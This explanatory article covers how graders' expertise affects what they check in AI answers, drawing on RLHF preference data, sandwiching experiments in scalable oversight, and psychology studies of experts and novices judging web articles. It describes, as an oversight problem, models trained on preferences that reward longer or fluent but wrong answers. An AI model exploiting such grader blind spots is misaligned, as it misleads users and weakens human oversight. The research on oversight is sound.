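# How an Evaluator's Expertise Changes What Gets Checked in AI Answers

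## What can an evaluator check in an answer, and how do researchers find out what was checked?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, and people grade many of the answers. These graders include paid annotators, specialists, and ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. What they can check depends on what they know. A cardiologist can tell whether a paragraph about heart rhythm is correct, while a reader with no medical training can tell that it is clear and has references but may be able to judge little else. Psychologists who study credibility described this difference for web pages well before chatbots existed. For AI answers, too, we can ask which parts an evaluator examines and how domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject, changes that.

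It matters who does the grading because developers train models on the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, and developers use these pairwise preferences to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. AI-generated judgments have taken over some of the work, but the leading labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. If graders favour the wrong thing, the model will learn to favour it too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two such errors as common in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers win.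 Developers do not always choose graders for their knowledge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in a 2022 project, the AI company Anthropic picked annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and let them decide what "helpful" meant.

Preferences are also used to rank finished models. Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-2026. That July it added an optional ranking that combines the votes with automated fact-checks, since few voters can check claims by hand. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how factual it was. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because a model that declines to answer makes no false claims but wins few votes.

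### Testing non-experts against experts

As models improve, fewer people can tell a good answer from a bad one unaided. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people supervise AI on such tasks anyway. These methods are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether a method worked if nobody can judge the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the oversight method being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical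 training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians later review the result.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects, and another answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without it. The researchers excluded one of the five people in each group from the results. The person excluded from the exam group had scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the rest. A sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who can't already do the task, so its outcome depends heavily on who is chosen.

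Google DeepMind has used the same arrangement for fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited raters online for *Human-AI Complementarity*, screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, and had them judge 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. Unaided, the recruits matched reference labels from high-quality raters 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine matched them 87.7% of the time. Sophie Bridgers says in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, that the aim is for the raters and the AI together to reach the level of expert fact-checkers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who want software but lack the expertise to specify it, and measures success by the remaining gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

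This kind of score gives the share of verdicts that were right but doesn't show how people reached them. A rater who rejects a false answer because its formatting is sloppy gets the same credit as one who spotted the falsehood, but will miss the next false answer that is neatly formatted.

### Three kinds of feature in one answer

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot what a twin-turbo engine is and whether it suits everyday driving, and gets this invented reply:

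> A twin-turbo engine has two turbochargers, which use exhaust gas to force extra air into the cylinders. The larger turbo works at engine speeds below 2,500 revolutions per minute, and the smaller one takes over above that. This handover shortens the delay that drivers notice when they press the accelerator. A 2019 report by the Norvane Institute found that twin-turbo engines use 15% less fuel than single-turbo engines of the same power. For everyday driving, a twin-turbo is clearly the better choice.

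The second sentence is false. In engines that use their turbos one after the other, the small one comes first because it needs less exhaust gas to spin up. The reply also omits the caveat that many twin-turbo engines have two turbos of equal size that work side by side, so the handover it describes never happens in them. Suppose that the Norvane report, which is fictional like the reply, compared turbocharged engines with engines that have no turbo. It would then not support the claim about fuel. The prose is orderly and confident, and gives no sign of these problems.

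An evaluator could check the reply's semantic features, which concern what it says, such as whether the turbo sequence is accurate, whether anything important is missing, and whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. Surface features concern how the reply presents its content, such as its length, its fluency, its confident "clearly" and the number of references. Source features concern where the reply comes from. For example, a user who has had good answers from this chatbot before may accept the reply for that reason alone.

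The presence of a citation is a surface feature, but whether the cited report supports the claim is a matter of content. A reader who knows nothing about engines could still check this by opening the report and looking for twin turbos. The reversed order of the turbos is harder to catch because the reply contains no sign that it is wrong.

### What each kind of check requires

In 2011, Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen, psychologists at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, proposed the 3S-model, a general model of trust in information. It is named after three kinds of features: semantic, surface and source. According to the model, each kind requires something different of the reader. They tested it on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article and readers rarely know who wrote it. Lucassen (2013) explains the reasoning in *Trust in Online Information*, a thesis that includes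 the original paper.

In the model, the checks a reader can make depend on the reader's knowledge, skills and experience. Domain expertise enables semantic checks, in which readers compare a statement with what they already know. A mechanic can compare the turbo sequence with engines from the workshop. Most other people have no such knowledge, but they can fall back on information skills, a general ability to find and judge information on any subject. These skills enable surface checks, since a reader has to know what a feature usually indicates, for instance that references suggest research. Past experience with a source enables source checks, which don't require reading the text at all.

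The reader uses these checks to decide how much to trust the answer, so only the features the reader was able to use can affect that trust. The result then becomes part of the reader's experience of the source, so a chatbot whose errors go unnoticed gains a good reputation. *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation* (Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues, 2013) revised the model to stress that topic familiarity and information skills enable readers to use particular features. In the paper's example, a college student reading a long, well-referenced article on an unfamiliar topic has the skills to see that it looks credible, but will probably miss its factual errors. The same student would have good reason to be satisfied with the twin-turbo reply.

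An evaluator who is able to make a check may not make it. Experts still use surface and source features, and the resources can work together, as when a specialist knows which journals in the field deserve respect. Lucassen and colleagues warn that the kind of feature someone checks does not show how slow or thorough the check was. Recognising a familiar fact is a semantic check, but it takes only a moment and little thought. They class vetting the quality of every reference as a surface check, although it is slow, systematic work. Only relying on the source is almost inherently quick. A careful non-expert may therefore spend half an hour on the twin-turbo reply and miss an error that a mechanic sees at once.

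The mechanic may also miss it. BJ Fogg, who studied web credibility at Stanford University, argued in 2003 that a feature affects a judgment only if two conditions hold. The reader must notice it, which Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, calls prominence, and must then interpret it as a good or bad sign. Fogg writes the relation as a product:

prominence × interpretation = credibility impact

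If either factor is zero, the impact is zero. A mechanic who skims the reply may not notice which turbo comes first, and so may not use their expertise. A child may notice that the reply cites a report but attach no meaning to it. Fogg suspected that what readers notice depends most on their involvement, meaning their motivation and ability to scrutinise. This fits an earlier experiment in which typing errors hurt a web page's credibility more when people needed the information more. The 3S-model also explains which readers can use which features.

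The contrast between experts and novices is older than either theory, and Lucassen traces it to Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), who asked physics experts and novices to group problems by how similar their solutions were. The two sets of groups hardly overlapped. Novices grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as a block on an inclined plane, whereas experts grouped problems by the physical principle that would solve them. Greater abstraction does not always help. In Adelson's (1984) study of computer programming, teaching fellows did better on abstract questions about what a program does, but undergraduates did better on concrete questions about how it works.

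The analogy between physics problems and credibility judgments is loose in places. The inclined plane is part of what a physics problem describes, while "surface" in the 3S-model means the length and layout of a text. Chi and colleagues showed that experts and novices see different things in the same material, but it took separate experiments to find out whether novices rely on presentation when they judge a text.

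### Four ways to see what was checked

The simplest way to learn what people checked is to ask them. In a 2002 study by Fogg and colleagues, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, 2,684 people compared two live websites and commented on the credibility of each. The researchers sorted the comments by the features they mentioned, and 46.1% mentioned the look of the design. Lucassen and Schraagen asked 657 people whether they trusted a Wikipedia article and invited them to explain why, which 79% did. One participant objected that "larger turbos do not work better at lower speeds", which is clearly a semantic check. This method is limited because people may not know, or may not report, what influenced them.

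Researchers can record people's reasons as they judge by asking them to think aloud. Lucassen and colleagues had 40 school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students do this while judging ten Wikipedia articles each. The researchers coded every remark about credibility as semantic or surface. "Every claim is referenced, that's a good thing" counted as surface. Thinking aloud gives a much fuller record than a comment written afterwards, but the participants knew their task was to evaluate. Their remarks show what they can check when asked, and they may check only a fraction of that in ordinary reading.

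A third method is to plant errors in a text and see whose judgment changes, without relying on what people say they checked. For a 2011 experiment, Lucassen and Schraagen took articles on car engines and reversed facts in a quarter or half of the concepts, keeping the length and layout the same. Two garage owners who saw the true and altered statements side by side told them apart with 92.3% accuracy, so someone who knew the subject could detect the errors. In the experiment, experts' trust fell as the errors increased, but novices' trust did not. Because only accuracy varied, this is good evidence that the experts were responding to content.

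Planted errors have to be clear-cut, however, or nobody could say who was right. *EduPanel* (2026) had twelve expert raters review AI-generated scores for teaching videos, after replacing some of the scores with ones that were at least two points off. It left out cases where the experts had reached no clear consensus or where a rater would have needed knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test of attention fair, but it excludes many of the errors for which expertise matters most. In the twin-turbo reply, a researcher could easily plant the reversed turbos. The missing caveat would be harder to use as a planted error, because two engineers might disagree about whether so short an answer needs it.

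Regression, the last of the four, infers what people checked from a large number of verdicts. Researchers measure features of each answer, such as its length and its accuracy according to experts, and fit an equation that predicts the ratings. For a choice between answers A and B, a simple version is:

log-odds that people prefer A = b₁ × (length of A − length of B) + b₂ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

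The fitted weights, b₁ and b₂, indicate how strongly preferences follow each feature when the other stays the same. Psychologists' lens model is based on equations of this kind. The method works on ordinary votes without explanations from the voters, but features of real answers tend to occur together. Arena notes that a long response with many facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote, while the extra facts introduce more errors. If the equation includes length but no measure of completeness, a large weight on length could mean that voters like long answers or that they like thorough ones.

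### Why stated reasons can mislead

Much of the evidence on experts and novices consists of reasons that people gave, and one thing that can distort those reasons is the question itself. Early in 2002, researchers telephoned internet users and asked how much a website's privacy policy would affect its credibility, and people said it would matter a great deal. Later that year, participants in Fogg and colleagues' study visited real sites, and almost none of them noticed the privacy policies. Fogg's explanation is that the telephone survey measured only how people interpreted the feature, because the caller had already made it prominent by naming it. Similarly, a grader who is asked whether citations matter in an AI answer will probably say yes, whether or not that grader ever looks at one. For this reason, Lucassen avoided detailed trust questionnaires and asked a single question about trust,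 followed by an open invitation to explain.

Open questions can miss some of what people check. Fogg describes noticing and judging as quick and usually subconscious, and Lucassen accepts that experts cannot put some of their knowledge into words. People may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In the think-aloud study, nobody brought up Wikipedia's reputation, although the researchers suspected that it had raised trust.

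People can give reasons for a choice they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 online participants compare pairs of AI-written texts. In 200 trials, the researchers switched the texts after the participant chose, presented the rejected text as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. Some participants missed the switch and defended the text they had rejected, citing merits that it had and their real choice lacked. Others also reported nothing wrong but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some trace of their first judgment. A fluent and specific reason is therefore not proof that the evaluator had that reason before reaching a verdict, though the experiment does not show that stated reasons are usually invented.

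Evaluators may sometimes have had no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They are mainly concerned with value judgments, which may have no right answer. The order of two turbos is a matter of fact, but a grader who does not know it and has to choose anyway is in much the same position, and will have to base the choice on something else in the answer.

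## What do experts and novices check when they judge web articles?

Most of what psychologists know about how people judge information on unfamiliar subjects comes from studies of web articles. The most direct test is an experiment that planted errors in articles about car engines. Lucassen and Schraagen recruited 317 people they classed as experts, mainly from forums for car enthusiasts, and 340 novices, mainly from general forums. Each participant read one article of about 600 words from the Dutch Wikipedia, on V-type engines, boxer engines or twin turbos. They then answered yes or no to whether they trusted it, without being able to look back at it. The researchers wanted people to read as they normally would, so beforehand they said only that they would ask for an opinion.

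Each article had three faulty versions besides the original. In the worst one, even the opening definition was wrong. The article on twin turbos, for example, defined twin-turbo engines as diesel engines.

| Version of the article | Experts who trusted it | Novices who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% | 69.8% |
| Errors in 25% of concepts | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Errors in 50% of concepts | 71.3% | 69.0% |
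| Errors in 50% of concepts and in the definition | 64.6% | 72.7% |

The fall in experts' trust is only borderline statistically significant (p = .05), and the novices' ups and downs could easily be chance (p = .30). The researchers looked for a reason for the novices' dip at 25%, such as an article that contradicted itself, and found none.

Experts also trusted the original article more than novices did. Lucassen suggests that experts gained confidence from seeing facts they already knew. Novices lacked this confirmation, and some wrote that they could not be sure about an article on a subject they knew nothing about. Domain expertise may therefore raise trust in sound articles as well as lower it in faulty ones.

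The reasons people gave fit this account. Of those who explained their verdict, 38.2% of experts gave a semantic reason, compared with 6.7% of novices. Novices more often mentioned surface features (47.9%, against 32.8% of experts) or that the article came from Wikipedia (33.7% against 25.2%). People cited Wikipedia about as often for trusting an article as for distrusting it. The researchers classified each explanation by its dominant feature, so these figures leave out any other features a person mentioned.

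### How closely did trust follow accuracy?

The percentages in the table mix two things: how well a group told sound articles from faulty ones, and how ready it was to trust articles in general. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates them. The measure of how well a group told the articles apart is called d′ ("d-prime"), and here it is:

d′ = z(share who trusted the original) − z(share who trusted the worst version)

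The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a group trusts both versions equally often, d′ is 0, whether the group trusts nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The experts' d′ is 0.923 − 0.375, or about 0.55, and the novices' is 0.518 − 0.605, or about −0.09. Under the theory's usual assumptions, an expert who saw the original and the worst version side by side would pick the original about 65% of the time, and a novice about 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. These values are rough because each percentage comes from some 70 to 90 people. The 95% interval for d′ is about 0.1 to 1.0 for experts and about −0.5 to 0.3 for novices. The groups probably differ, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

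Each participant read only one version, so these d′ values describe groups rather than individuals. The experts' 0.55 could mean that most of them were slightly sensitive to errors. It could also mean that about one in five spotted the errors and rejected the article, while the rest noticed nothing and trusted it as often as they would have trusted the original. The difference matters to anyone hiring expert graders, because in the second case they would benefit from identifying the experts who spot errors.

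### Why most experts trusted the worst article

Nearly two-thirds of the experts trusted an article that was wrong about half of its concepts and about its own topic. One likely reason is that the study counted as an expert anyone who worked in the car industry or considered cars a hobby. Someone can love old sports cars without knowing how two turbos work together. The researchers asked about work and hobbies because asking people whether they were experts might have prompted them to read like experts. Together, the experts who gave reasons mentioned 62% of the planted errors, though any one of them may have known only a few of the facts.

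Readers also had little reason to be careful, since they gained nothing from a correct verdict and no one had told them to look for mistakes. Lucassen suspects that many experts skimmed the article, recognised some of the facts that were still true, and assumed the rest was true. 58% of the experts' explanations rested mainly on surface features or on Wikipedia's reputation, which were the same in all four versions and so could not reveal the mistakes. The yes-or-no question may also have hidden some successes, because an expert who found one mistake could still reasonably say they trusted the article overall.

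### Thinking aloud about familiar and unfamiliar topics

Two years later, Lucassen and colleagues published their think-aloud study, which allows a cleaner comparison because the same person judged articles on familiar and unfamiliar topics. The researchers telephoned participants in advance to ask what did and did not interest them, then picked articles to match. They also varied article quality, using the grades that Wikipedia's editors give. After each article, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

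| Group | Semantic remarks, familiar topics | Semantic remarks, unfamiliar topics | Trust in better articles | Trust in weaker articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils (13) | 63.4% | 50.7% | 5.69 | 4.74 |
| Undergraduates (12) | 41.6% | 23.4% | 5.76 | 4.52 |
| Doctoral students (15) | 43.1% | 26.5% | 5.37 | 4.84 |

In every group, people talked more about content when they knew the topic. An interest in the topic was enough for this, even without expertise. More than half of the students' remarks concerned presentation even on familiar topics, so knowledge added checks of content without replacing checks of presentation.

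The pupils' figures count against treating semantic remarks, those about content, as a sign of expertise. On topics the pupils knew nothing about, 50.7% of their remarks were semantic. That is nearly twice the doctoral students' share on unfamiliar topics and higher than their share even on topics they knew. The pupils also made more semantic remarks on unfamiliar topics, 163 against the doctoral students' 110, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person talked.

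Lucassen and colleagues explain this by the pupils' limited knowledge of how to judge an article. Checking whether it is true is the obvious method, and the 14-year-olds tried it whether or not they could do it. A typical remark was "It doesn't ring a bell, it could be true." The older students knew what else to check, and about 30% of their remarks concerned references, compared with 0.5% of the pupils'. A count of semantic remarks therefore measures how often people tried to check accuracy. A grader who writes at length about accuracy may, like the pupils, be attempting a check they can't do.

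The study's other main claim is that only people with better information skills matched their trust to the quality of the article. Undergraduates and doctoral students trusted the better articles significantly more than the weaker ones, while the pupils' difference was not significant. But the pupils' average gap (0.95 points) was larger than the doctoral students' (0.53), and was not significant because the pupils disagreed far more with one another about the weaker articles. The researchers tested each group separately and did not report a test of whether the gaps differed between groups, which weakens the claim. The pupils also read Dutch articles, which the researchers had graded themselves, while the others read English ones. "Weaker" mostly meant short and unfinished, since the researchers expected even the weaker articles to be free of large errors. The older students could therefore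 tell thorough articles from thin ones, but there is little evidence of whether they could have caught a false statement.

Another problem is that the researchers' tests treat hundreds of remarks as separate pieces of evidence, although they came from only 40 people. Someone who likes to talk about pictures will do so in article after article, so ten such remarks from one person tell us less than one remark from each of ten people. Adjusting for talkativeness gives everyone equal weight but doesn't make one person's remarks independent. Two analyses of the undergraduates' recordings show how much this can matter. *Trust in Wikipedia* (Lucassen and Schraagen, 2010), the study the recordings came from, averaged the percentages for each of the 12 undergraduates and found no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar topics (p = .95). The 2013 analysis counted remarks and found a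 highly significant difference (p < .001). Counting is only part of the explanation, because the two analyses also sorted the remarks differently, into eleven categories in 2010 and two in 2013. In both analyses, people commented on whether a text was correct almost only when they knew the topic.

### Caring about references without reading them

Lucassen, Noordzij and Schraagen tested whether students look at the references that matter so much to them. They gave 23 college students four Wikipedia articles with altered reference lists. In two of the articles, the references came from a different subject. The article on comets, for example, had references about the pope, and the one on infrared light had references about Triceratops. The researchers also varied the length of the lists, from about five entries to about 25.

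Afterwards, 17 of the 23 students said that they had paid attention to the references. Only six had noticed that half of the articles had references on the wrong subject, and nine had noticed the differences in length. The researchers call this "reference blindness", meaning that people value references but are mostly satisfied if there are some. Readers don't need to know astronomy to see that a book about the pope is an unlikely source for an article on comets. The students didn't look closely enough, even though the researchers had explicitly asked them to judge credibility.

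Trust fell from 5.72 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale when the references were unrelated. The six students who noticed are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because each would have had to lower their ratings by about 3.5 points. Some students may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The order of the articles may also have lowered trust, because every student saw the two with unrelated references last and may have grown more critical or tired by then.

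The students' attitude to Wikipedia seems to have affected how references influenced their trust. Among those who generally distrusted Wikipedia, unrelated references lowered trust, and the length of the list made no significant difference. Among those who trusted it, longer lists raised trust, and the effect of unrelated references just missed significance (p = .058). Suspicion may make people read a reference list instead of glancing at it, but each group had only about a dozen people, so this evidence is weak.

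### Experts and consumers on health and finance sites

Wikipedia articles look much alike, which makes them convenient for experiments but unlike most of the web. In *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) had eight health experts and seven finance experts judge live websites in their own fields. Each expert compared ten sites in pairs, ranked all ten and explained their choices. The researchers then compared the results with those from Fogg's large study of the general public, which included the same sites.

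The main difference was in how often consumers and experts mentioned design. It came up in 41.8% of consumers' comments on health sites but in 7.6% of health experts' comments. For finance sites, the figures were 54.6% for consumers and 16.4% for experts. One consumer could not say why they preferred a health site, but guessed it was the page layout or the colours.

The experts rarely mentioned accuracy, however. It came up in 1.5% of the health experts' comments and in none of the finance experts'. Health experts talked most about the reputation of the organisation behind a site (43.9%), followed by whether articles named their sources (25.8%) and what motives the owner might have (22.7%). All eight ranked the US National Institutes of Health first, and one explained, "I don't have to look at their Web site (although I did!)". Finance experts looked more at content, but mainly at how much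 educational material a site offered and whether it was biased. In the 3S-model's terms, the health experts relied heavily on source features, and part of their expertise was knowing which sources deserve trust.

This differs from the car experiment partly because the task was different. A reader can check a 600-word article line by line, but can't check the accuracy of an entire website in a few minutes. Unlike the public, the experts also had reasons to be thorough, since they took part under their own names, received $100 and knew that a consumer organisation had commissioned the study. *Please advise*, a later British study of people who had used the internet for health or financial advice, suggests that motivation explains some of the gap between experts and the public. It reports that these people looked for signs of trustworthiness similar to those experts looked for.

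The two groups ranked the sites in a similar order, despite giving such different reasons. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the rankings of experts and consumers correlate at about 0.86 for health and 0.82 for finance. Organisations with good content and a good name could usually afford good design, so consumers reached similar rankings with less effort. The clearest exception was ShareBuilder, an online stockbroker. Consumers ranked it third of ten, and one praised the smiling man on its home page. The experts ranked it seventh because they thought it pushed people to trade often and presented only one view of investing. Overall, the rankings show that judging by looks worked fairly well on these twenty sites, though Stanford and colleagues call consumers' judgments poor. It failed when the quality of a site's design didn't match the quality of its advice.

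### Irrelevant science that impresses non-experts

Technical wording is harder than page design to separate from content, because a sentence about the brain makes a claim that could be true or false, but a reader may take it merely as a sign that the text is scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this by giving people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only repeated it in other words. Half of the explanations also contained neuroscience that added nothing. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in The New Atlantis, the expert participants confirmed that this material was irrelevant to the logic.

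One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The neuroscience version of each explanation added that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuits.

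All three groups in the study (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) preferred good explanations to bad ones. Even the novices could therefore judge content to some degree, since spotting a circular explanation takes careful reading more than knowledge of the brain. But adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and even to the neuroscience students. It didn't make them more satisfying to experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

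The finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing to non-experts has held up fairly well. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on lay people. In the paper's own online study, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. According to the paper's statistical model, the effect disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience, and beyond that point irrelevant neuroscience lowers the ratings.

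Their expertise scale runs from no high-school diploma through various degrees to a professorship in neuroscience or a related field, so its lower steps measure general education. Only 84 of the 430 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in such a field, so the trend may reflect schooling as much as knowledge of the brain. The more expert participants were also not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some people with years in academia gave two or three points to an explanation that only restated the result. Expertise seems to have made participants less likely to be impressed by neuroscience, but not much better at noticing that nothing had been explained.

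The same team found a different pattern among their own students. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own but only 0.28 with neuroscience added. The bad one scored close to zero with or without it. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the average settled only after about 400 students. Since everyone rated the same example, the results may reflect that example more than they reflect biology students. In the online study, ratings differed about as much among the 18 examples as between good and bad explanations.

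Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* and found little support for the idea that pictures of the brain are especially persuasive. In an experiment described by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, neuroscience text raised ratings of explanations, but a brain image didn't raise them further. According to several studies that Väth and colleagues cite, the text's effect isn't just due to making an explanation longer. People do generally like longer explanations, though, and *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that they also prefer explanations that give the phenomenon an empty label.

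Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One abstract included an extra sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense in that context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. All the participants were highly educated and used to reading research, so general information skills were not enough to prevent the effect. Familiarity with equations seems to have helped, even in people whose degrees were in neither anthropology nor sociology. This suggests that domain expertise can help people judge texts outside their field when those texts use material from their field to seem impressive.

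### From web articles to AI answers

Like Wikipedia articles, AI answers have no known author and all look alike. They are also fluent and well organized on almost any subject. In 2002, health experts marked down the worst site for its spelling errors and sensational tone, but wrong answers from current chatbots seldom have these flaws.

The older students in the think-aloud study could make up for what they did not know because weak Wikipedia articles are usually short and have few references, since nobody has done much work on them yet. A language model can give a wrong answer the same length, headings and references as a right one. The car experiment, in which every version looked alike, therefore probably better reflects how non-experts judge AI answers. In that experiment, novices' trust had no measurable relation to accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers deliberately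 reversed many facts, while an AI answer may contain only one error, which even a knowledgeable reader could miss. A model can also easily produce technical detail that explains nothing, and the neuroscience studies suggest that such detail would impress mainly people who can't judge it.

Readers of AI answers usually know which system wrote them, but telling people the source may not help those unfamiliar with the topic, who most need a warning. In another experiment in the dissertation, Lucassen and Schraagen showed 41 students Wikipedia articles either in their usual layout or as plain documents that didn't reveal the source. Knowing the source changed trust only among students familiar with the topic, and only for weaker articles, where it lowered their average trust from 5.02 to 4.13. The students were already well informed about Wikipedia, and people may react differently to the name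 of an AI company.

Graders who compare two AI answers have one advantage over the readers in these experiments, who mostly judged one article at a time. If the answers contradict each other about which turbo comes first, at least one must be wrong, and a novice can see that the order needs checking.

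## Do experts and lay people judge AI answers by different features?

Studies only partly support the assumption, common among writers on AI evaluation, that experts check what a chatbot says while other people go by how it sounds. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) illustrates the assumption by contrasting a novice who looks at the tone or length of a medical answer with a clinician who checks whether it judges the urgency correctly, but doesn't test whether people behave this way. Several other research teams have asked people with different levels of expertise to judge the same AI output. Some collected the criteria people would apply, and others collected preferences or reports of errors. The groups ranged from one person to several hundred.

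### What experts and their clients ask of an answer

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, five people who had received nutrition advice, and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, such as a question about diet and Crohn's disease (a bowel condition) or a request for a hint on a half-solved equation. Participants wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. The researchers gave five language models the same task.

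For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wrote that recommended cereals should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts, and one model wrote that the answer should assess the added sugar in detail. All three criteria concern content, but only the dietitian's would let a grader reject an answer that recommended a sugary cereal.

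Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts write fact-based criteria, lay users emphasise usability and presentation, and language models write procedural checks that stay close to the wording of the request. Their counts show less clear differences between the groups. The table gives one combined count for criteria on topics they classed as accuracy and another for those on readability and layout. The figures are averages per person or model over all three requests, and "after" covers criteria that participants added or revised after seeing the answers.

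| Group | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Readability and layout, before | Readability and layout, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Language models, nutrition | 14.2 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics teachers | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Lay users, mathematics | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Language models, mathematics | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

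Before they saw any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about readability or layout, as the usual assumption would predict. But the lay users in nutrition wrote nearly as many accuracy criteria as the dietitians did. They may have cared about accuracy without being able to check it, like the school pupils in the think-aloud study. The language models wrote the most accuracy criteria, and these were also the most generic. One, for example, was that an answer should state the quadratic formula correctly.

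### How seeing an answer changes the criteria

After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote more criteria about readability and layout than the lay users did. A researcher who interviewed people only at this stage might have concluded that dietitians care more about presentation than their clients do. Researchers use the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they read answers, so any list of criteria depends on when people wrote it.

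At this stage, the criteria from all three sources also began to include things that the answers already contained. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. A language model generated a criterion that answers should identify the cereal's high sugar content, but only after it had processed an answer that did so, while a dietitian had asked for the sugar content from the start. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that evaluators adjust their standards to what they have just read, and here they had all read the same answers.

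Agreement of this kind is a poor sign of quality because graders who take their criteria from an answer will tend to approve of it and are unlikely to notice what it leaves out. The human participants partly avoided this because they also wrote criteria about gaps and mistakes. When one answer on weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. One of the models wrote a general criterion against harmful diets, but this doesn't help a grader who doesn't know which diets are harmful.

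People who compare answers for RLHF usually see the answers straight away, so they are in the same position as the participants at the second stage. Szymanski and colleagues recommend having experts write detailed criteria before they see any output. This would at least record what the experts expected, though their expectations may differ. One teacher wanted an explanation of quadratic equations to leave out what the discriminant does (it shows how many solutions an equation has), while another wanted its implications included.

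Experts also wanted answers to leave out some correct information. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", whereas a model's criteria called for explaining how it relates to refined grains. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the steps that followed. A grader who rewards only completeness would mark down the answers these experts preferred.

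Each group had only five people, so some of these differences may reflect individuals rather than expertise. The participants also only said what they would look for. Nobody tested whether a grader using their criteria would catch more wrong answers.

### Whose preferences do AI judges share?

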